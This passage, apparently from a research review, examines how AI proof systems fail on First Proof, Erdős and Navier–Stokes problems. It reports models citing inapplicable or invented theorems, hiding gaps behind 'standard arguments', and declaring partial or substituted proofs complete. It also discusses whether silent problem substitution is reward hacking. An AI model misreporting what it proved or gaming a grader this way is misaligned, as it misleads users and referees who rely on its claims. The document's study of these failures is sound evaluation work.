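Sometimes the source exists and contains the theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply. Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, which is made by giving the strip a half twist and joining its ends. The proof depends on the fact that paper bends but does not stretch. The First Proof problem replaces the paper with triangular pieces that shrink along the edge of the strip and stretch along their other two sides. The task is to prove that $\sqrt{3}$ is still the limit.

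Momus (submission 2D) applied Schwartz's theorem to a case it doesn't cover. The theorem assumes that nothing stretches, but the problem requires stretching. The step is therefore unsupported, although the theorem is true, the citation is real, and the conclusion is correct. Momus did describe its solution as only partial.

Some answers to Shmuel Weinberger's question in the first batch misused a rule about the *Euler characteristic*. For a surface made of flat faces, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. An octahedron has $6 - 12 + 8 = 2$. Gluing each point of its surface to the opposite point halves each of these numbers, giving $3 - 6 + 4 = 1$. The octahedron is a double cover of the glued surface, with two points for each point of that surface. A double cover has twice as many pieces of each kind, so if the number of pieces is finite, its characteristic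 is also twice as large.

Weinberger's question involves infinite spaces, where mathematicians can't count the pieces and have to define the characteristic another way. The doubling rule can then fail. Weinberger describes a space and its double cover that both have characteristic 1. If the rule did hold, it would settle the question immediately. The infinite space in the question has characteristic 1, so any space it covers twice would have characteristic 1/2, which is impossible because the characteristic is always a whole number. The rule is a tempting shortcut, and it is correct in most of the settings where students first meet it.

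In submission 5C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held "everywhere". The problem was to decide whether a certain random process has at most one *invariant measure*, a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. The difference between "almost everywhere" and "everywhere" can change the answer. For example, a particle might jump to a uniformly random point between 0 and 1 at every step, unless it starts at exactly 1/2, in which case it stays there for ever. The next position is spread over the whole interval from almost every starting point, since the only exception is a point that a uniform draw hits with probability zero. The uniform distribution is invariant, but so is the distribution that always puts the particle at 1/2. A proof that ignored the exception would wrongly conclude that there is only one invariant measure.

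The submission had called this property the "key point", so the wrong citation hid the central difficulty. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil, whose main model was also GPT-5.5 Pro, solved the same problem with a proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. That proof used a new estimate to prove a similar continuity property instead of citing one. The same underlying model can therefore help prove the hard step correctly or cover it with a bad citation, depending on the run and the harness.

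### Local steps that do not fit together

In the last of the four forms, every step may be correct on its own. On a Möbius band, for example, one can call one side "up" near any point, but these choices can't all be consistent all the way around the band. A proof would therefore be wrong if it used them to define an "upper side" of the whole band.

In the first batch, Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether a surface in four-dimensional space, built from flat faces with four meeting at every corner, can always be smoothed while preserving a certain geometric property. The two best answers correctly showed that smoothing is possible near each corner, using essentially the same algebra as the human proof. The next step was to combine these local smoothings into one.

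One answer wrongly assumed that regions around the edges could avoid overlapping the regions around the corners. Every edge ends at a corner, so any region containing the whole edge must overlap the region around that corner. The other answer smoothed the corners first, which changed the surface near the edges, and then applied a procedure for edges that worked only on the original shape.

Abouzaid could tell that both proofs had a gap before finding either error, because neither discussed whether the local choices were compatible, which is needed to turn local facts into a proof. Locating one of the errors still took a careful reading. Both proofs can be repaired, so the answer was not false, but the repairs require significant computation.

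### The hardest step gets the least space

The second batch's referees complained that AI proofs spell out the routine parts and gloss over the hardest ones, and several of these cases fit that description. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, one submission explained an equation with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". On a topology problem that all four systems solved, the answers gave more detail about standard facts than a mathematician would want and left out some of the less standard arguments.

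The effect was most damaging on a problem by Sam Payne and Jidong Wang about reversing the order of certain geometric objects. They divided the work into three stages: realising that the answer is yes, constructing the map, and verifying that the map always lands where it should. They estimated that an advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of managing the first two stages and a 40–50% chance of completing the verification clearly and correctly. None of the four submissions passed.

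ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof (8C) was clear and spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step, it offered one vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments that do not suffice, and references to important works that are irrelevant to the claim. ProofCouncil's attempted proof (8A) asserted that the key fact was already in the literature, but one of the two works it cited proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true, but after long discussion they had only some ideas for proving it. A false step can therefore be a true claim that the proof does not justify, which leaves the same gap as a false claim.

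On a problem about von Neumann algebras, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (10C) had a workable strategy but cited a paper for the main technical result without indicating how to apply it. On a problem about lattices, Momus solved an easy case and then declared the proof complete on the basis of an unjustified claim.

How First Proof selects problems may help explain this. The organisers looked for problems that need a nonstandard idea and dropped those that followed quickly from a published result. The routine parts of a solution resemble thousands of textbook arguments in a model's training data, but the crucial step is new by design. A model that cannot find that step can still write the kind of sentence that usually appears there, since human authors also write "by standard arguments" when they expect the reader to fill in the details. If the incentive explanation is right, training rewards such a sentence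 over an admission of failure.

This makes length a poor guide to which parts of a proof are correct. Several pages of correct detail can surround a one-paragraph gap, and the detail takes time to check.

### An audit of eight proofs

In June 2026 Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried, on a small scale, to count unsupported premises. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three questions from the first batch, written by Hairer, Blumberg and Paul Nelson, with a prompt that First Proof had used. They planned three runs of each question, but one run hit a usage limit, leaving eight proofs. All eight were wrong or incomplete.

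They looked for fabricated citations first. A program extracted 22 references and searched for each in an online archive of papers. It matched 16 and left six unresolved, five of them from answers to Blumberg's question. The search confirmed no fabrications, but it didn't show that all 22 references were genuine. The matching was also lenient: it accepted an entry that gave an author the wrong initials, and it paired another reference with a paper on gravitational waves whose author had the same surname.

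Reading by hand, however, turned up at least one unsupported premise in every proof. The audit also counted real theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. On Nelson's question, one proof applied a known result about an integral as if an extra "twist" in the formula made no difference, although the question was about that twist.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built an automatic detector. It searches a proof for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument", then passes each sentence it finds, with some surrounding text, to a second model. The second model checks whether the proof depends on the claim and whether the claim lacks support. The detector confirmed five unsupported premises in four of the eight proofs, and all five had also been judged real in the manual reading.

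The first check missed the other four errors because nothing in their wording signaled a problem. One proof expanded powers of a shifted random field as if ordinary algebra applied, though the formula needs further corrections in three dimensions. No phrase marked this step as a claim. By the audit's estimate, a second check that compared the conditions of each named theorem with the setting of the proof would have caught three of the four, but not the expansion, which names no theorem.

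These results can't show how common unsupported premises are. The questions were chosen because the February models had already failed on them in this way or by fabricating citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was far weaker than the best models of the time. Only one person did the manual reading. The detector's flags were correct in all five cases, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of only about one half. The sample also contained no sound proof, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag one.

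The audit suggests that stronger models may fabricate more citations while weaker ones rely more on phrases like "fundamental result", though its eight proofs are too few to settle this. The comments on the February tests give this idea little support. Abouzaid and colleagues report invented sources on only one of the ten questions, but false or unjustified mathematical claims on at least five.

### Why searching the literature is not enough

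Letting the model search the literature and base its claims on what it finds is a common proposal, and it would help with some false steps. Anyone who opened Guth's paper at Proposition 9.1 would see that submission 4C had invented its theorem. But Banerjee and Bhattacharjee point out that a search triggered by citations can't test a claim that has none, and a model with access to every relevant paper can still assert that two measures are equivalent without consulting any of those papers.

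That argument has a limit, because the fact that refutes the false premise in Hairer's question is in the literature. James Glimm observed long ago that equivalence with the free field fails in three dimensions. A system that searched the literature for every important claim, cited or not, might well have found this. But it would have to recognise which claims are important, and the audit's detector did so in only half of the proofs.

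A model can find the right paper and still misuse it. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found Hairer's note but overstated what it proved, and Momus misapplied Schwartz's theorem. The harnesses in the second batch tried to check their citations, but the referees still found many faults.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives more recent evidence, with referees scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil both had web search, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's solutions were correct, so at least three correct proofs had inadequate citations. This is still an improvement on the second batch, where only two of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers had no flagged fault, and one of those was 4C, with its invented theorem. First Proof describes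 frontier models as citing substantially better than before.

### Fewer errors and subtler ones

Errors can become rarer and subtler at the same time. Suppose a model makes 100 false steps, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. A better model, or a harness that checks drafts, might remove 90% of the obvious errors but only 30% of the subtle ones, leaving 8 obvious and 14 subtle. The total would fall by more than three-quarters, but the subtle share would rise from 20% to 64%. A referee would see far fewer bad proofs, but the typical error would be harder to spot.

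The numbers are invented, but First Proof's results from February to October are strong evidence that errors have become rarer. OpenAI's October release is further evidence. OpenAI withdrew or repaired just under 5% of the results within days, and Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal at the frontier of mathematics. The 5% is a minimum, since more errors may surface later, and it covers only results that OpenAI chose to release.

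There is less evidence that errors are getting subtler. Submission 5C fits the idea, since only an expert was likely to notice the missing "almost". But the same model wrote 4C, and all three referees caught its invented theorem. On Guth's problem, Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. Doubling the size of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every scale.

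Models behind the frontier, at least, were still making crude errors in October 2026. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of systems in which several models search for proofs together, includes a run where Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a problem solved. It incorrectly claimed that the constant it was looking for was exactly 3/5 and that a known bound of 2/3 could be improved. First Proof's reviewers judged Humanize, which solved none of the problems in the third batch, to be generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

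To test fairly whether newer models make subtler errors, researchers could give referees wrong proofs from successive models, on problems of similar difficulty, and time how long the referees take to find the first error. Errors on harder problems are harder to find whoever makes them, so without such a test it is hard to separate a change in the models from a change in the problems.

Even crude errors can take a long time to find, because referees don't expect them. After the first batch, Abouzaid told Scientific American that checking the answers had been difficult and that no human who understood the vocabulary would make some of the mistakes. Referees can usually skim the elementary steps when a colleague uses advanced terms correctly, but in a model's proof they have to check those steps too, such as whether the proof puts an edge and its endpoint in separate regions.

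## Solving a different problem from the one posed

In *problem substitution*, the model solves an easier or different problem and presents the result as an answer to the one posed. Every line of the proof can be correct, in which case a referee will find the fault only by comparing the theorem with the question, not by checking each step.

### How a statement shifts

Suppose a user asks for a proof that there is a number $k$ such that every positive whole number is a sum of at most $k$ squares. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that $k = 4$ is enough. Some numbers need all four, such as $7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1$. A model that can't find a proof might solve a different problem instead.

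| Change | What the model proves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Changed quantifier | For every $n$ there is a $k$ such that $n$ is a sum of at most $k$ squares | Write $n$ as $1 + 1 + \dots + 1$ and take $k = n$ |
| Added hypothesis | If every prime is a sum of at most four squares, so is every $n$ | An identity of Euler's combines the sums for two numbers into a sum for their product |
| Weaker conclusion | Every $n$ is within $2\sqrt{n}$ of a square | Take the largest square that is not above $n$ |
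| Special case | Every power of 2 is a sum of at most two squares | Each one is a square or twice a square |
| Trivial reading | Every $n$ is a square, if the number squared need not be whole | $n = (\sqrt{n})^2$ |

All five statements are true and all five proofs work, but none of them answers the question.

The change in quantifier order is easy to overlook because both versions use nearly the same words. In the question, $k$ comes first, so one value has to work for every $n$. In the substitute, $k$ comes after $n$ and can grow with it. Adding up ones gives $k = 7$ for the number 7 and $k = 1{,}000$ for the number 1,000, so this proof doesn't produce a single $k$ that works for every $n$. Sometimes the stronger version is false. For example, every $n$ has a larger number $k$, but no single $k$ is larger than every $n$.

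In some attempts at Paul Nelson's question from the first batch of First Proof, the model solved a weaker problem. The question concerns integrals attached to certain representations $\pi$ of matrix groups. Nelson asked for a single function $W$ that works for every $\pi$, but in these attempts the model built a $W$ that depended on $\pi$. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, this version is much easier and its solution is well known. The model noted that it had weakened the problem in some of these attempts, but not all.

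A model can safely prove a different statement if the new statement implies the original. For example, the question above asks only for some $k$, so a proof of Lagrange's theorem, which is stronger, would answer it.

### A construction that the question had ruled out

Lauren Williams's question, also in the first batch, is about a *Markov chain*, a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are the orderings of a list of distinct numbers, such as the six orderings of 3, 2 and 0. A *stationary distribution* gives each state a probability that stays the same as the chain runs. Williams specified each probability as the ratio of an "interpolation ASEP polynomial" to an "interpolation Macdonald polynomial", and asked whether a nontrivial chain has these probabilities as its stationary distribution. She defined a nontrivial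 chain as one whose moves can be described without using the interpolation ASEP polynomials.

The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe for building a chain with any desired distribution. Let $\pi(\mu)$ now stand for the desired probability of state $\mu$. In the simplest version, each state has $d$ neighbours. The chain picks a neighbour $\nu$ at random and moves there with probability $\min(1, \pi(\nu)/\pi(\mu))$. Otherwise it stays put. The probability of being at $\mu$ and then moving to $\nu$ is

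$$\pi(\mu)\cdot\frac{1}{d}\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi(\nu)}{\pi(\mu)}\right) = \frac{1}{d}\min\big(\pi(\mu), \pi(\nu)\big),$$

which stays the same if $\mu$ and $\nu$ change places. The moves in each direction therefore balance, and the distribution does not change.

This argument is correct, but it would work as well for any other positive probabilities, so we learn nothing about these polynomials from it. It also uses the desired formula to define the moves, which the question did not allow. Some answers replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula from work by Ben Dali and Williams, so the polynomials no longer appear by name, but the chain is just as trivial.

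Another common response replaced the interpolation polynomials with the better-known ordinary ASEP and Macdonald polynomials, for which Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published a chain. A reader from outside the field would see a plausible chain and a correct proof, and might not notice that the response had dropped the word "interpolation".

### Weaker theorems and partial results

Submission 4B in the second batch, from the UCLA harness, responded to Larry Guth's problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes by proving a different, weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, much of the text covers trivialities and an estimate that also appears in Guth's solution, but the submission never uses the estimate to prove anything.

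ProofCouncil's answer, 4A, didn't prove Guth's theorem either, and the editors rejected both answers. But 4A went beyond the existing literature and made very clear that it did not establish the main result, so the editors thought it could count as a partial solution. They mention no such admission in 4B. The same mathematics can be a partial result or a substitute for the problem posed, depending on whether the model labels it correctly. Momus, the Princeton harness, labeled its solution to a combinatorics problem partial at the start, but wrote much of the rest as if the solution were complete.

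Inventing a definition, as Momus did for "properly proximal", also changes the problem.

### The wrong side of a yes-or-no question

Two other submissions from Momus, 1D and 8D, kept to the question but set out to prove the wrong answer.

Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński asked whether there is an infinite structure in which, roughly, each symmetry has an effective definition based on some finite list of elements, but no single list works for all the symmetries. The question depends on the order of the quantifiers. The other three systems proved that such a structure exists, but Submission 1D tried to prove that there is none. It also spent most of its length verifying an unnecessary hypothesis that it had added.

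The order-reversing map in Sam Payne and Jidong Wang's problem always exists, but Submission 8D tried to show that it sometimes does not. The referees also could not parse some of the submission's sentences.

A proof of a false statement must contain a false step, so checking each line can expose this failure, whereas it may not expose a substituted problem. Mathematicians also often start by trying to prove something false. Sucharit Sarkar and two coauthors spent two to three hours trying to prove a property of the object in his problem before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately. All four AI systems got that problem right. The set-up may also have contributed to Momus's failures, since its developers reported signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

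One precaution is to try both to prove and to disprove the statement. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system in which some groups of agents worked on versions of the problem whose solution would prove smoothness, and others on versions whose solution would disprove it. For a user with a single model, Liu recommends asking it to "prove or disprove" any statement that may be false.

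### When the question is loose

A model can also solve the wrong problem when a question's wording can be read as an easier problem, even if the question contains nothing false. Erdős Problem 728 is about how large the gap $a + b - n$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Without further conditions, the gap can be as large as one likes for a trivial reason. If $b = n$, the gap is $a$ and both products equal $a!\,n!$, so the divisibility holds for every $a$.

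The website that collects Erdős's problems did not make the intended conditions of Problem #728 clear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had produced the formal proof. Participants in the website's forum discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed that this was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they thought he intended. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of that version.

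In that final result, $a$ and $b$ must lie between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and ½, which rules out the trick with $b = n$. For any positive constants $C_1 < C_2$, there are infinitely many such examples in which the gap lies between $C_1 \log n$ and $C_2 \log n$. The same systems reached this result within two days of getting a clear statement, so the loose wording was much of the reason the first answer was only partial.

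Loose wording also makes it hard to count successes. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős's problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. They give these reasons for the other three:

- Problem 741 uses the word "density". The *density* of a set of whole numbers is the limit of the share of numbers up to $N$ that belong to it. If the share keeps fluctuating, the *upper density* is the highest level it keeps returning to, and the *lower density* is the lowest. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remains open.
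- The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12.
- For Problem 138, it resolved only a variant, which Erdős had also posed.

In Problem 26, one of the four clear cases, the agent also worked on a variant, but this time the change was harmless. The agent disproved a weaker claim, which implies that the original, stronger claim is false too.

A problem can also require more than anyone knows how to prove. On Milojević and Sudakov's problem about weighted coins, two systems failed with incorrect solutions meant to cover the full range of probabilities $p$. ProofCouncil passed with a correct partial answer, which gave a proof for $p = 1/k$ and for $p = 2/k$ with $k \geq 6$, and counterexamples for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

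### What a Lean proof certifies

Formalising a problem in a language such as Lean means choosing one reading of it, but Lean can't check whether that reading is the one the user meant. If someone formalises the question about sums of squares but allows the squares of any real numbers, Lean will accept the trivial proof with $k = 1$.

Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so $3 - 5$ is 0. If a formal version of Problem 728 uses natural numbers, the gap $a + b - n$ is 0 whenever $n$ is larger than $a + b$. This doesn't affect the theorem about logarithmic gaps, because those gaps are positive, but in another problem it could make a false claim provable.

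A checker can stop the model from changing the problem statement. In FrontierMath Erdős, the checker rejects a submission unless its statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to the official ones. But somebody still has to check the official statements. Bloom reviewed the 18 that an automated pipeline had produced, and where an existing library offered several versions of a problem, he chose the one that represented it best. When an original problem contained several possible questions, he picked the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest.

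Checking which statement was proved is much less work than checking the proof. Liu puts OpenAI's Lean certificate for its Navier–Stokes theorem at about 230,000 lines, but anyone checking what it proves needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations is to determine whether a fluid flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The official description lists four statements that would settle it, labelled A to D. A and B are versions of the claim that the flow stays smooth, and C and D are versions of the claim that it can break down.

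In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had proved C and D. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound in finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI says this resolves the Millennium Problem, though it does not intend to claim the prize. The description of its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, lists C and D as the theorems that Lean has checked.

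Liu objects that the result "is not the unforced Millennium Problem". C and D explicitly allow a force, so the objection is about which question matters. A proof without a force answers a different and more natural question, whether a fluid can break down on its own. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted such a proof on 20 November. OpenAI's announcement mentions the force clearly, but the abstract of the written proof, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, does not. Readers have to infer the force because the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without one.

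In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written proof, so it can't show that the written proof is correct. Liu instead describes them as disputing whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

In one small example, GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0$ for $x \geq -1$ and asked to write the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x = 0$. The model instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the resulting proof, although the argument it was supposed to confirm was wrong.

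In OpenAI's work, one of their two examples is a bound on the solution $N^{-1}F$ of an auxiliary equation with input $F$. The written proof and the Lean code give, respectively,

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{C^r}$ measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order $r$. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of $F$. Both proofs add up contributions from infinitely many frequencies. In the written proof these shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while the Lean proof makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, at the cost of the extra derivative. The other example is a bound involving pressure, where the Lean code uses a different argument and reaches a different bound.

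Neither mismatch undermines the theorem, because the Lean proof establishes it with its own bounds. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, but they don't claim it is wrong. In its repository, OpenAI promises formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean the main theorems but not every argument behind them. The critics' point matters most to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its lemmas.

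The critics also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still check a particular statement.

### Misreading the question or satisfying a grader

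An and colleagues believe that when a model changes a problem without saying so, it is reward hacking, which means it changes the problem so that a grader will accept its answer. A simpler explanation is that the model misread the question.

Some cases look like misreading. Several wrong answers to Joe Kileel's question in the first batch claimed that certain algebraic relations do not exist, and Kileel thought they "seemed to get confused about the question setup midway through". A model has many chances to lose track of a condition during a long solution.

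Other cases are harder to explain this way. The organisers of the first batch kept only questions that the systems could restate in their own words before answering. Some of the model's answers to Nelson's question acknowledged solving a weaker problem, so in those attempts the model had detected the difference. Some answers to Williams's question replaced the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent formula. This may have been an attempt to get around the ban, or the model may have used the formula simply because it was convenient.

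In the Navier–Stokes case, GPT-6 Astra produced OpenAI's Lean formalization in 17 hours. When Bastounis and colleagues asked the same model, at its Ultra setting, whether the formalization had translated the bound on $N^{-1}F$ faithfully, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. Their prompt made the task easier by naming the lemma and mentioning their suspicion. Still, the model's ability to recognise the mismatch suggests that the mismatch arose because Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whatever route it takes.

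A model might also switch to a more familiar problem without any pressure from a grader. Ordinary Macdonald polynomials presumably appear much more often in its training data than interpolation ones, so a model asked about interpolation polynomials may work with ordinary ones instead.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If misreading is the cause, substitutions should become rarer when the user repeats the crucial condition, and the new problem should sometimes be harder. If models substitute to satisfy a grader, the new problem should almost always be easier, and substitutions should occur mostly on problems the model can't solve. If familiarity is the cause, the new problem should be the best-known one similar to the original, whether or not it is easier. The substitutions on Nelson's, Williams's and Guth's problems all led to something easier or already solved. But a model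 that switched to a harder problem would probably just fail, and nobody would record the attempt as a substitution.

A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, with one grader checking only whether each proof is valid and the other also checking whether the theorem matches the question. If the first copy solved a different problem more often, the grader would be at least part of the cause. A simpler test would give a fresh copy of the model the original question and the theorem from a finished run, and ask whether they match. If the copy usually identified the mismatch, that would show the model can understand the question, but not whether the original run lost track of a condition or dropped it to get an answer accepted.

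## Dead ends and abandoned plans

A model can use its whole compute budget on routes that lead nowhere, or start on a route that would have worked and then abandon it. It may lack the mathematical judgement to tell a promising route from a hopeless one. Or it may be able to tell them apart but lose track of what it has tried and what it was doing. Poor judgement requires a better model, but notes, plans and a division of labour may be enough to fix poor organisation.

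Unproductive search takes three forms that need different remedies. In *early abandonment*, the model leaves a workable route at its first hard step. In *persistence*, it stays on a dead end, as ChatGPT 5.2 Pro did with its unworkable plan for the polynomial inequality in First Proof. In *repetition*, it goes back to a route that has already failed. A written record should prevent most repetition, since avoiding it takes little more than remembering what failed. Persistence is harder to prevent because somebody has to decide that a route is hopeless, usually without proof. In early abandonment, the model may wrongly conclude that a good route is bad, or it may drift away without reaching any conclusion.

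### The arithmetic of leaving

Suppose a route to a proof has five hard steps, all of which the model could complete, but at each one it abandons the route with probability 0.3. It then finishes the route with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. If it starts from scratch every time, it needs about six attempts on average and begins a hard step 16.5 times instead of five. If it keeps notes and resumes where it left off, the average falls to about seven hard-step starts. Much of the extra work therefore comes from repeating steps the model had already completed.

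Now suppose that only one route in five can work. A model that never leaves a route succeeds 20% of the time, because if it starts on a dead end, it stays there. The model that leaves with probability 0.3 has only a 3.4% chance of success on each route it starts, but its overall chance rises to 21% after seven starts and 64% after thirty. When most routes are dead ends and the budget is large, even leaving at random is better than never leaving.

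### Measuring early abandonment

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named early abandonment *underthinking*. They studied open models that show their reasoning, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They used another model to split each response into "thoughts" wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. On average, responses with wrong answers had 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than those with right answers.

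Hard problems produce more switching and more errors, so those figures don't show that switching causes errors. Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts rose with problem difficulty, and *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that underthinking did too. A model that understands nothing about a problem will also switch from one approach to another.

To separate the two cases, Wang and colleagues showed each thought to two judge models, along with the problem and the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either judge was fully confident. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. The *underthinking score* measures how much of a wrong response comes after the first of these:

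$$\text{score of a response} = \frac{T - C}{T},$$

where $T$ is the length of the response in tokens and $C$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response with no correct thought scores zero, and a model's score is the average over all its wrong responses. In one example QwQ went through 25 thoughts in 7,681 tokens, although the first thought, which ended at token 411, could have led to the answer. That response scores 0.95.

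A more accurate model doesn't always have a lower score. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ on both the AIME 2024 contest and the hardest problems in MATH500. Its score was lower than QwQ's on AIME 2024, 37% against 65%, but higher on the MATH500 problems, 65% against 58%.

The judges are a weak point in this method. Wang and colleagues tested them on 90 final thoughts, and they wrongly approved about 18% of the bad ones. If that error rate applied independently to every thought, the judges would approve at least one thought in 75% of responses made up of seven bad ones. The errors are probably not independent, since judges will make more mistakes on some problems than on others, but these mistakes could still account for most of the 70% figure. The judges also had the answer, which makes it easier to see promise in an idea.

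### Penalising switches

A better test is to make the model switch approaches less often and see whether it solves more problems. A language model gives every candidate token a score before picking one. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words like "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of each thought, which divides the odds of choosing such a word by about 20. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, later tried the same penalty on four other open models. The results on AIME 2024 were as follows.

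| Model | Tested by | Correct without penalty | Correct with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Wang and colleagues | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wang and colleagues | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Peng and colleagues | 27.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Peng and colleagues | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Peng and colleagues | 60.4% | 62.5% |
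| Qwen3-32B | Peng and colleagues | 67.1% | 67.5% |

Six of the seven models improved, most of them only slightly. The contest has only 30 problems, and Peng and colleagues ran each one eight times, so the loss for Qwen3-8B amounts to nine answers out of 240. That loss could be due to chance, and the gains in their half of the table could be too. The largest gain was for QwQ, the model Wang and colleagues used to tune the penalty, although they tuned it on earlier years of the contest.

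Prompting DeepSeek-R1 not to give up on ideas halfway reduced its use of switching words less than the penalty did. The number fell from 13.8 per response to 12.0 with the prompt and to 5.7 with the penalty. Accuracy fell slightly with the prompt, to 72.4%.

Peng and colleagues object that a penalty on every switch also discourages the model from leaving a bad approach. To find thoughts worth keeping, they take a thought that the model abandoned, make the model continue from it while suppressing words such as "wait" and "but", and keep the thought if the continuation reaches the right answer. They then train the model to prefer that continuation to what it originally wrote. After this training, Qwen3-8B solved 64.6% of AIME 2024 with 30% fewer tokens. A successful continuation doesn't prove that the abandoned thought helped, because the model might have solved the problem without it.

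They also tested whether training had made the models worse at abandoning a wrong idea, by forcing them to continue from a wrong first idea. Qwen3-8B recovered and found the right answer 23.5% of the time before training and 26.6% after. The model had learned to switch ideas less often without getting worse at recovering from a bad start, which is some evidence that many of the switches it no longer made had been useless.

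### How often leaving is right

In a puzzle with finitely many positions, a program can work out whether a partial attempt could still succeed. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check to follow Qwen3-8B through logic puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Their system turns each run into a tree of intermediate results and checks at every step whether the current branch can still reach a solution.

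When switching words were used to detect underthinking, half of the flagged steps abandoned a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. Penalizing these words would therefore suppress good decisions as often as bad ones in these puzzles.

The three forms of unproductive search had quite different costs:

- When the model abandoned a branch that could still have worked, it typically spent about 21% of the run's tokens elsewhere before coming back, if it came back at all. When it wrongly rejected a good branch after checking it, the figure was about 38%, and it seldom returned. Neither mistake made a wrong final answer noticeably more likely, because the model usually found another way.
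- Runs that hit the token limit had spent a larger share of their tokens on dead branches than runs that reached an answer.
- Repeating earlier work was cheap. Deriving a known result again took about 1% of all tokens, and so did checking one again. The costly kind of repetition was going back to a branch that the model had itself rejected, which was more common in runs that hit the limit.

A model that checks a good branch and rejects it has judged badly, while one that drops the branch and later returns to it may have no plan. Li and colleagues found both behaviours, so neither bad judgement nor the lack of a plan explains every case. In a sixth to a third of failing runs, depending on the task, the model had a complete, correct solution at some point but didn't submit it.

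Even with this much information, early abandonment is hard to identify. Human annotators agreed with only 32% of the abandonments the system flagged, compared with 78% of its unsupported deductions. Li and colleagues also exclude mathematical proofs from their claims, because no program can determine whether a route to a proof is still open. The finding that abandonment wastes tokens more than it reduces correctness may not apply to research problems, because they may have only one route that anyone could complete, while a puzzle often has another that the model can find in time.

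### Wandering

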